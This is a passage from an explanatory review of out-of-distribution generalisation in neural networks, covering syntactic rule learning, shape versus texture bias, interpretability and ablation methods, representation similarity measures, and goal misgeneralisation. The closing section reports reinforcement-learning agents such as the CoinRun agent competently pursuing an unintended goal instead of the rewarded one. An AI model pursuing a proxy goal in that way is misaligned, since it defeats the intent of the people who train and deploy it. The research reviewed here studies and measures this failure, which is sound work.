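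Linguists call such a sentence centre-embedded, because a clause interrupts the main one. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" is right-branching, because its extra clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the statements the networks had to copy, using 50 seeds for each version. All networks scored 100% in-distribution.

When the copied statements were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the main-clause rule. When there were no copied statements, or only right-branching ones, none of the 50 seeds produced that rule. Qin and colleagues suggest that neighbouring words are enough to match subjects with verbs in right-branching sentences. In centre-embedded sentences, the network has to match a subject with a verb on the far side of another clause, so tracking the sentence's structure is more efficient.

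Small changes to the mixture had large effects:

| Right-branching share of the copied statements | Behaviour on the diagnostic sentences |
|---|---|
| 0% | Mostly the main-clause rule |
| 1% | The main-clause rule much less often |
| 10% | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| 99% | The first-auxiliary rule |
| 100% | About 25% accuracy, close to guessing |

At 99%, the networks scored 0% on the main-clause rule, which means they followed the competing rule perfectly. Removing the remaining 1% of centre-embedded statements raised their score to about 25%, but only because they no longer followed either rule.

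Qin and colleagues also found that the results depended on the number of distinct grammatical structures among the centre-embedded statements. With at least 50, networks reliably learned the main-clause rule. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With fewer than 5, training was stable again, but the networks didn't consistently follow either rule. In one such experiment, with a single structure, networks applied the main-clause rule to diagnostic sentences whose structure resembled the familiar one, but did so only about 25% of the time on the most dissimilar ones. This resembles the behaviour of the students who answered from remembered examples.

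### Runs that never settle

Some of the networks trained by Qin and colleagues kept switching between rules. Their in-distribution accuracy was steady while their OOD accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, in some cases until the end of training. To measure this, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|

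TV stands for total variation, and |T| is the number of tests. A network that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6. One that climbs from 0% to 100% once in 150 tests, without falling back, has a TV of 1/150, or about 0.007. TV separates a run that changes its rule once from one that keeps changing.

In all five data mixtures, every run with stable OOD accuracy ended at 0% or 100%, and only unstable runs ended in between. Unstable runs were more common in mixtures with substantial shares of both kinds of statement, but some seeds still settled on one rule in those mixtures.

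Testing a single checkpoint can therefore mislead in two ways. An oscillating network may score 80% at one checkpoint and 20% at the next, and a network that looks stable may still change with more training. On the original training data, every run scored 0% on the diagnostic sentences when its training loss levelled off, but many later moved towards the main-clause rule. Someone who stopped training at that point would have concluded that this architecture learns the first-auxiliary rule, no matter how many seeds they used.

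Stopping every network at a common loss threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the loss is already flat when the rule changes. It is safer to choose a series of late checkpoints in advance, such as the last ten, and report the OOD result at each. If the results still vary, the network has not settled, and its score at the final checkpoint shouldn't be used to decide which rule it learned. The same caution applies to the parentheses networks, since only 53% of them settled by Li and colleagues' criterion, which requires OOD accuracy to stay either at or below 20% or at or above 80%.

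### Shape against texture

Nobody can write down complete rules like these for photographs, so researchers have set visual cues against each other instead. The best-known example involves convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Researchers had tested CNNs on silhouettes and outlines, but CNNs may do badly on these pictures simply because the pictures look so unlike photographs.

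Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, and tested four CNNs and human volunteers on them. The volunteers saw each image briefly and then chose one of 16 categories.

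The score is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue:

shape bias = n(shape) / [n(shape) + n(texture)]

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The CNNs had shape biases between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and its shape bias rose to 81%. This showed that the architecture could rely on shape when the training data required it. The finding that CNNs rely on texture became widely accepted, and the test became standard.

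The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, and there were many. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one that gives 80% and 20%. When they let a set of CNNs choose from all the categories they had learned, the networks averaged 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers. Restricting the choice to the test's own categories changed these averages to 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, the formula therefore gives a shape bias of 16% from the first pair of averages and 40% from the second.

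### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the images and the procedure. The textures also contained colour and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the picture. The volunteers answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

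They instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs treated in these ways. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

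| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet-50 rows support the second point well, since the architecture is the same in both. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

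The comparison between texture and local shape is less reliable because the treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling on the finer grid left only about 18% of the shape signal. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't prove that the network depends more on local shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, as the researchers acknowledge, and these edges alone may confuse a network.

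Kim and colleagues took a third approach. They used separate sets of images in which either shape or texture is clearly recognisable, and recorded how highly the network ranked the correct category. They too found no strong texture preference in a standard ResNet-50. Texture's share of the combined score was 49% on their images, compared with 77% on the older conflict images. Two quite different methods agree, which is better evidence than either result alone. But a network's ability to recognise an isolated cue doesn't show how much weight it gives that cue in a normal photograph.

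### What a forced choice can show

Conflict tests and suppression tests can give different results even when both are valid. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. In a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 3 points to "cat", the texture adds 4, and no other category gets more than 1.

If the cat has an elephant's texture, "elephant" wins 4 to 3. With images like this one, the network's shape bias is 0%. But "cat" still wins 3 to 1 if the researcher removes the texture from the original photograph, and 4 to 1 if the researcher removes the shape instead. The suppression test therefore shows that either cue is sufficient without the other. Texture wins the conflicts because it is slightly stronger.

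As with the blurred wolf, the result also depends on how strong each cue is in the image. If the elephant texture added only 2.5 points, shape would always determine the answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is to the network. In its experiments, networks sometimes relied on the more available feature even when another predicted the answer better.

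A forced choice shows which cue prevails in a given set of images, and researchers can use it to compare observers who see the same set. It can't show how well a network uses the other cue. A higher shape bias doesn't prove that a network has become better at recognising shapes, since the score also rises if the network becomes worse at recognising textures.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks use the arrangement of an image's parts. Each pair of test images is made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both images, so it has to use the arrangement. Training on repainted pictures and two other methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on this score. Two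 transformers with about 75% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 24% and 78% on the pairs.

Suppressing cues one at a time can also mislead, because if two cues can replace each other, removing either does little harm and both appear unimportant. Suppressing cues in combination helps with this. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two features at once, the networks did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

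### Discrete rules or a continuum

In the evidence example, texture could outweigh shape by any amount. By contrast, Li and colleagues see the clusters in the parentheses networks' answers as support for the view that following a rule is categorical. The 79 transformers trained on question formation likewise separated into a first-auxiliary group and a main-clause group. The stable runs of Qin and colleagues, which all ended at 0% or 100%, also support this view, as do the addition networks of Zhao and colleagues, which mostly succeeded or mostly failed on longer numbers.

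*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports something similar for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. When the researchers varied network width and attention strength, the networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to another. But the networks often contained several imperfect copies of one of these algorithms running in parallel, so a sharp change in the main algorithm didn't mean that each network had one clean procedure.

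The parentheses results are also less clear-cut than the word "categorical" suggests. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 28 scored at least 90% on the test strings, about 20 scored below 10%, and around 130 fell in between. Some of these may follow a third rule that nobody has described, as the one-layer networks that scored 55% turned out to do, so an intermediate score doesn't prove that a network mixes the two rules, but it isn't evidence for two discrete rules either. Qin and colleagues say their own OOD scores are clearly bimodal only if they exclude the unstable runs. The copies of BERT described earlier also had widely varying scores on sentences with subject and object swapped.

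*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for a continuum between two strategies. In one of its tasks, a transformer sees a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. One strategy is to work out which of the training urns the balls come from. The other is to estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far, which also works for a new urn. A weighted average of the two strategies' predictions matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, and the weights shifted with the number of urns and the length of training. Even so, one strategy or the other dominated under most conditions, with a fairly clear boundary between the conditions that favoured each.

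A graded mixture can produce such a boundary if the weights respond steeply. In a Bayesian average of two strategies, the weight on the first is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the logarithm of the odds in its favour. At Δ = 0 each strategy gets half the weight. At Δ = 5 the first gets 99.3%, and at Δ = −5 it gets 0.7%. A quantity that varies smoothly across networks would therefore leave most of them near one extreme and a few in the middle. If the network then has to output a single word, even a weight of 60% can look like complete commitment.

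The same reasoning applies to the unstable runs. A small change in weights can reverse many of a network's answers if its two tendencies are almost balanced, while a network with a strong preference gives the same answers as before. A steep continuum would therefore also produce stable scores near 0% and 100% and unstable ones in between. Ahuja and colleagues found that networks trained on ambiguous sentences contained separate parts that followed each rule, even when the network as a whole followed only one.

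When a task has two explicit rules, it is reasonable to say that a network follows one of them if its answers match that rule on nearly every diagnostic input at several late checkpoints. Researchers can check whether it also retains some of the other rule by recording the probability of each answer, not just the final choice. Changing the training mixture in small steps would also help, because intermediate probabilities near the boundary would suggest a steep continuum rather than a true switch. For shape and texture, a continuum is the better starting assumption, since ordinary photographs contain both cues and a network gains nothing in training by ignoring either.

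## Checking the behaviour against the network's internal mechanism

A network's answers to diagnostic inputs can show which rule it follows on them, but different mechanisms can produce the same answers. For example, some of the parentheses networks judged out-of-distribution strings by their first symbol, and two explanations of these networks fitted every string within the trained lengths. Examining a network's internal activity and connections can help decide between such explanations.

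The most demanding version of this check has a fixed order. The researcher infers a mechanism from the network's activity on trained inputs, works out how a network with that mechanism would respond to a particular OOD input, and only then runs the input. A wrong mechanism can fail this test, whereas a researcher who has already seen the OOD responses can adjust the explanation until it fits. (The reduced-dynamics graphs of timing networks are not predictions in this sense, because they come partly from running the networks beyond the trained trials.)

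### Two ways to ignore an irrelevant input

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, followed this order with RNNs of 100 neurons. The task was a form of context-dependent integration. One input stream carried evidence about motion and the other about colour, and the network had to choose left or right using the stream that a cue selected.

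They used three activation functions: ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For each function, they trained 100 networks without constraints and 100 in which every neuron had to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the cortex. This gave six architectures and 600 networks with similar performance.

To find the mechanism, the researchers fitted a latent circuit to each of the ten best networks of every architecture. A latent circuit is a network of eight nodes whose activity should reproduce both the large network's activity and its choices. They fitted each circuit at least 30 times from random starting points and kept the best fit. The circuits accounted for 95% to 97% of the variance in the outputs and 71% to 92% of the variance in the activity.

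In the ReLU circuits, the cue for motion inhibits the nodes that receive colour evidence, so this evidence doesn't reach the output. In the tanh circuits, the cue instead pushes the colour nodes to the top of the tanh curve and the motion nodes to the bottom, and their contributions to the output cancel. Motion evidence then moves the motion nodes onto the steep part of the curve, which changes the output, while colour evidence only pushes the colour nodes further along the flat part.

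One unit of each kind shows why these mechanisms differ outside the training range. Let s be the strength of the irrelevant input, which never exceeds 1 in training. The inhibited ReLU unit computes max(0, s − 1.5), and the saturated tanh unit computes tanh(2 + s). The numbers 1.5 and 2 are illustrative and don't come from the trained networks.

| Irrelevant input s | Inhibited unit, max(0, s − 1.5) | Saturated unit, tanh(2 + s) |
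|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.964 |
| 1 (edge of the training range) | 0 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.000 |

Within the training range, both units almost completely block the irrelevant input. When that input exceeds 1.5, the ReLU unit starts to pass it on, while no positive input can raise the tanh unit's output by more than 0.036. Strong irrelevant input should therefore affect the choices of ReLU networks but not those of tanh networks, as Tolmachev and Engel found.

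The sigmoid networks behaved like the ReLU networks, although the paper mentions this result without showing the data. Their latent circuits used inhibition. This is informative because the sigmoid, like tanh, levels off at high values, so its shape alone might have suggested that sigmoid networks would behave like tanh networks.

### What the test leaves open

The behaviour alone would not have been enough to identify saturation. A ReLU unit with much stronger inhibition, max(0, s − 10), also does not respond to an input of 3, and among positive inputs, only those above 10 would distinguish it from the tanh unit. Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on every OOD input a researcher tries.

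The ReLU and tanh networks differ in more than how they block irrelevant input, so another effect of the activation function could have contributed to the result. Comparing networks with the same activation function would be a stricter test. If the inhibition in the illustrative ReLU unit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, irrelevant input would start to get through at 2.5 instead of 1.5. A researcher could estimate the inhibition in each ReLU network and check whether it predicts the input strength at which that network's choices start to change.

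The illustrative units also suggest a test with negative input. At s = −3, the ReLU unit stays at 0, but the tanh unit falls to −0.76. This test would be more unusual because the input channels carried no negative evidence in training, but it could show that saturation blocks input of only one sign. A tanh network that resists strong positive input therefore doesn't necessarily resist all irrelevant input.

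### An unusual input for a language model

Researchers can derive an OOD input from a mechanism even in a large language model, which they understand only partly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit. Several attention heads help it count the characters in the current line by attending to the previous line break.

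The researchers then examined the same heads on a wider range of text. In listings of code changes, some of the heads attended to the separator "@@", which suggested that it might disturb the count in ordinary prose. Inserting "@@" into a passage without changing the length of the line disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, and the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous break.

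The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to check whether any odd pair would have this effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that lowered it strongly were mostly separators or pairs found in code, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the "@@" result alone, because pairs with a larger effect on the prediction tended to have a larger effect on attention.

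### Predicting a network's rule from its attention

Li and colleagues asked whether strings like those in training were enough to predict which rule each of their parentheses networks would follow on out-of-distribution strings. They looked at how strongly each attention head attends to each position at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer.

A position violates nesting if the string up to and including it contains more closing than opening parentheses. In "))((((", the first three positions are violations and the last three are not. Suppose a head gives the first three positions attention weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, and the other three 0.05 each. A threshold of 0.1 separates the two groups perfectly, so the head tracks violations on this string. The head would also track violations if the last three positions received the larger weights.

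Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. They found two main types:

- A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to violations.
- A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the last position is one, and more to the other positions if it is not.

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none followed NESTED. Li and colleagues counted a network as following NESTED if it scored above 50% on the OOD test. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above this cut-off, and 68% of all the networks above it had such a head. A score just above 50% is weak evidence that a network follows NESTED, so these figures show which rule a network follows more often, more than whether it applies that rule consistently.

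Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on networks they had set aside, using a stricter definition of NESTED based on each network's pattern of OOD answers. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen NESTED network above a randomly chosen non-NESTED one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Information used | Networks set aside at random | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
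|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's training settings predict which rule it follows better than its attention patterns do, if researchers already know how similar networks turned out. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, the settings are almost useless for prediction, but the attention patterns still help. General statistics such as the largest attention weight, none of which are specific to nesting, predicted the rule about as well as the hierarchical heads did. The heads are easier to interpret, but the researchers didn't need to recognise them to predict the rule.

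The approach also worked for question formation, where Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and its presence predicted whether a network used the main-clause rule (AUROC 0.76). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes making such predictions part of model evaluation, but calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for current methods.

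### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether hierarchical heads cause a network to follow NESTED, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any pattern in the attention but leaves the rest of the network intact.

For this analysis, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the OOD strings. Both types of hierarchical head were again more common in networks that followed NESTED. Ablating the violation-detecting heads moved the networks' answers away from NESTED, as expected if those heads help to apply the rule. Ablating the sign-matching heads moved the answers towards NESTED, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though they were more common in networks that followed it. The effects were usually weaker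 when the researchers ablated one head at a time, but were in the same direction.

Sign-matching heads may appear because a network has learned about nesting, even though their own effect on the answer favours accepting the string. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads could be side effects of learning NESTED, or could malfunction on OOD strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

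The result depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the OOD strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to move the answers away from NESTED for both types. So the evidence for suppression concerns heads that are sign-matching on the OOD strings, and researchers could not have identified all of these heads correctly from familiar strings alone.

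In question formation, ablating the attention heads that predicted the main-clause rule changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that these heads helped or hindered the rule.

### When a cause is a better predictor

A sign that has no causal role can help in choosing which of many networks to examine more closely, but its association with the behaviour may disappear when the training procedure or the inputs change. A part that the network uses to compute its answer should be more reliable in new conditions, and some evidence supports this.

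Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. They located the part of the model's activity that represents an intermediate result, copied it from a new question into questions the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the algorithm for the task requires. If the answers did, the model had probably computed the intermediate result correctly for the new question.

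The causal method was compared with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activity at the last word or symbol of the question. On the familiar version of the price task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the causal method 0.91. After a change in the currency format, the probe fell to 0.63, while the causal method only fell to 0.86. The causal method gave the best predictions in eight of ten out-of-distribution conditions across the five tasks. Some activity with a strong causal effect still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed that intermediate result equally well whether its final answer was right or wrong.

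These results are compatible with those for the parentheses networks. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted which questions a single model would get right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks would follow a rule. A side effect of learning a rule can show which networks learned it, even if the side effect doesn't contribute to any answer.

The two kinds of evidence can also lead to different conclusions about a single model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a feature that indicates whether a name has a certain role in a sentence. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the feature still identified the role perfectly, but ablating it had less effect on the model's output. The feature could therefore still be used to monitor the model, but could not be relied on to change its answers.

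### What an ablation can miss

Flattening the attention of the parentheses networks lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed their OOD answers substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). A researcher who ablated heads only on familiar strings could therefore have wrongly concluded that attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the missing attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on OOD ones.

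*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a part of the network that is necessary under the tested conditions may not be necessary on another distribution, where a different part could compensate. Researchers should therefore run ablations on the inputs whose responses they want to explain.

Ablation can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. If a neuron's activity is normally far from zero, setting it to zero is a large change, and the damage may come from the unusual state instead of the missing information. Researchers can instead replace the activity with its average or with the neuron's activity on another input. The choice can affect the conclusion, so a conclusion is safer if it holds for several kinds of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits in language models seemed to transfer slightly better to inputs from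 the same band as those used to find them. This advantage was significant in every model when the replacement activity came from other inputs, but it was not significant when the replacement was the average, and it disappeared when the replacement was zero.

### Many attention patterns for one task

Even a correct and complete description of one part of a network may reveal little about the rule the network follows. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer can generate properly nested strings of any length while attending equally to all earlier positions. A network without hierarchical heads can therefore still follow NESTED, which may be why Li and colleagues found no such head in about a third of the networks they counted as NESTED.

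Trained networks also show this variety. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with two kinds of brackets, using 40 random initialisations for each architecture. The networks reached at least 97% accuracy on familiar strings, but their attention patterns on a sample string differed from one another almost as much as random patterns would. The average difference was 2.20 in one version of the architecture, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

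Wen and colleagues found an internal property that helps predict how a network handles longer strings. Once a bracket has been closed, the matched pair should have no effect on later predictions. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, the contributions of the two brackets must cancel exactly for the network to predict perfectly at every length.

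A small imbalance matters because it can add up over a long string. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the signal identifying the correct next bracket has strength 1 and each matched pair leaves a residue of 0.01. A string of 26 brackets contains at most 13 pairs, so the residues add up to no more than 0.13. In a string of 500 brackets they can reach 2.5, which is larger than the signal. Both the score and the attention pattern could still look normal on short strings.

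The researchers trained their networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Networks with a larger imbalance did worse on the long strings. A training penalty that encouraged balance reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on them. This is evidence that better balance helps cause the higher accuracy. However, the penalty worked by making the network's outputs the same with and without extra matched pairs in front, so it may have helped in other ways too.

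### Comparing activity with a single number

Researchers who don't know the mechanism often use a single number to measure how similar two networks' activity is. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically why this number need not reflect how similarly the networks behave. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, in which the hidden activity can change greatly without changing the output because the output weights can compensate. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still did its task perfectly.

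The reverse is also possible. In a made-up example, a network must add x₁ and x₂, and a third input, x₃, is always zero in training.

| Network | Hidden activity (h₁, h₂) | Output | Response to (1, 1, 0) | Response to (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 2 |
| B | (10x₁, x₂) | h₁/10 + h₂ | 2 | 2 |
| C | (x₁ + 5x₃, x₂) | h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 7 |

A and B have different hidden activity but respond identically to every possible input. A and C have identical activity on every training input, so no similarity measure that uses only those inputs could distinguish them, but they respond differently whenever x₃ is not zero. The same problem may partly explain why the RNNs described earlier had similar dynamics but varied OOD errors.

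Different measures can also disagree about the same activity. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared three:

- Procrustes distance rotates one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.
- CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares which inputs produce similar activity in each network.
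- PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis) looks for directions in the two networks' activity that vary together.

PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy. CKA had the opposite weakness, because the strongest directions in the activity dominate it. In BERT's last layer, the researchers had to delete 97% of the directions, starting with the weakest, before the CKA difference exceeded the difference between two seeds. By then, the accuracy of a classifier using this activity had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

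They then tested whether the distances predict OOD behaviour. For each layer, they measured the distance between each network's activity on familiar inputs and that of the network with the best OOD accuracy, then correlated this distance with the gap in OOD accuracy. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

| OOD test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
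|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs on which lexical overlap fails, 100 copies of BERT | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms, 100 smaller BERT models | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numerical reasoning, the same smaller models | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted images, 100 image classifiers | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computed |

The first row uses the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, whose OOD accuracy varied widely. Their activity on familiar sentences gave some information about this variation, but the distances were of little or no use on the other tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that OOD accuracy may have varied too little in those tests.

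Later work has broadened the comparison, but the problem remains. *ReSi* (2024) provides six tests for 24 similarity measures, one of which checks whether a measure can distinguish networks that rely on different features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that some measures rated image classifiers' activity as more similar on images where the classifiers' predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed. Braun and colleagues found that similarity is more meaningful when networks are robust to noise in their weights. Their linear networks could tolerate input noise with almost any arrangement of hidden activity, but could tolerate weight noise only if the arrangement reflected the task.

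Untrained networks are a useful control. Tolmachev and Engel found that the activity of tanh networks differed from that of ReLU and sigmoid networks even before training, although training increased the difference. Different activity alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the trained networks solved the task differently. The latent circuits and the OOD test made the case much stronger.

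### When the two kinds of evidence conflict

If two networks have similar activity on trained inputs but still give different OOD answers when the researcher repeats the test, the behavioural difference is real, as it is for networks A and C. The next step is to record their activity on the OOD inputs and find where it starts to diverge.

If two networks' activity differs but their answers agree, they may be computing the same function in different ways, as A and B do, or the researcher may not yet have found an input that separates them. The mechanisms can suggest which inputs to test. For example, an input of 12 would show whether the tanh unit and the strongly inhibited ReLU unit compute the same function. If the mechanisms imply the same answer to every input, further behavioural tests cannot separate the networks, and whether they count as different solutions depends on the chosen criterion.

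When a prediction fails, researchers need to examine the network's activity during the failed trials. Suppose a ReLU network's latent circuit implies that strong irrelevant input should affect its choices, but the input has no effect. If the inhibited neurons stayed silent, the inhibition is stronger than the researchers estimated, and the proposed mechanism may still be right. If the neurons became active without affecting the choice, something else is blocking the signal, and the circuit is incomplete.

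When an internal pattern predicts the OOD rule but ablating it has no effect or the opposite effect, a researcher can reasonably keep using the pattern as a predictor for networks from the same training procedure, but should not call it the mechanism. Before ruling out any causal role, the researcher should repeat the ablation on OOD inputs, try more than one kind of replacement activity, and also disable components likely to compensate for the missing pattern.

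When a network has been tested on an OOD input, its response should outweigh any account of its internals. Internal evidence is most useful for untested inputs. For these, a proposed mechanism that has correctly predicted several OOD responses is a better guide than one that has only been fitted to trained trials.

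## Testing which goal or pattern an agent or language model has learned

An extrapolation test can also tell apart goals that a network might have learned. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If two goals require the same actions in every training environment, an agent earns the same reward whichever one it pursues. The diagnostic input is then an environment where the two goals require different actions.

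A test of goals also has to measure competence, because an agent that stops earning reward in a new environment may be unable to act competently there, or it may be competently pursuing a different goal. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation. To establish it, they have to show that the agent is still competent in the new environment and that a different goal predicts its behaviour there.

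### A coin that moved

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. It was then tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

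The large number of training levels matters because agents trained on only a few tend to memorise sequences of actions and fail when the level changes. This agent had learned to deal with obstacles in general. The recordings in *coinrun videos* show an agent trained in the same way. It still dodges monsters, but it goes to the end of the level without the coin and earns nothing before time runs out.

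An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right.

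The gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance with this many levels, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. The crude policy runs into monsters and gets stuck more often than the trained agent, and Armstrong and colleagues think this explains the difference. In one of their levels, the coin was in view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right wall.

A better control uses the same agent but makes the coin invisible, so that competence is equal in both conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that, averaged over ten seeds, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often. The coin may therefore have influenced their agents somewhat, though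 not enough to make them go to it reliably.

### How many training levels have to separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often the agents skipped the coin at test, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agents then sought the coin wherever it was. The same kind of network can therefore learn to seek the coin, and the original agents failed because their training levels never required them to.

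The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from a rival in three maze games. In one, a mouse should find cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, so the rival goal is to reach the corner. With ordinary training, this game and one with keys and chests needed such levels to make up about 10% of the total. The third game, in which the cheese usually lies on a dish, needed only about 1%.

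Including a small share of levels with the cheese away from the corner may not stop an agent from learning to always go to the corner. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average may therefore produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument.

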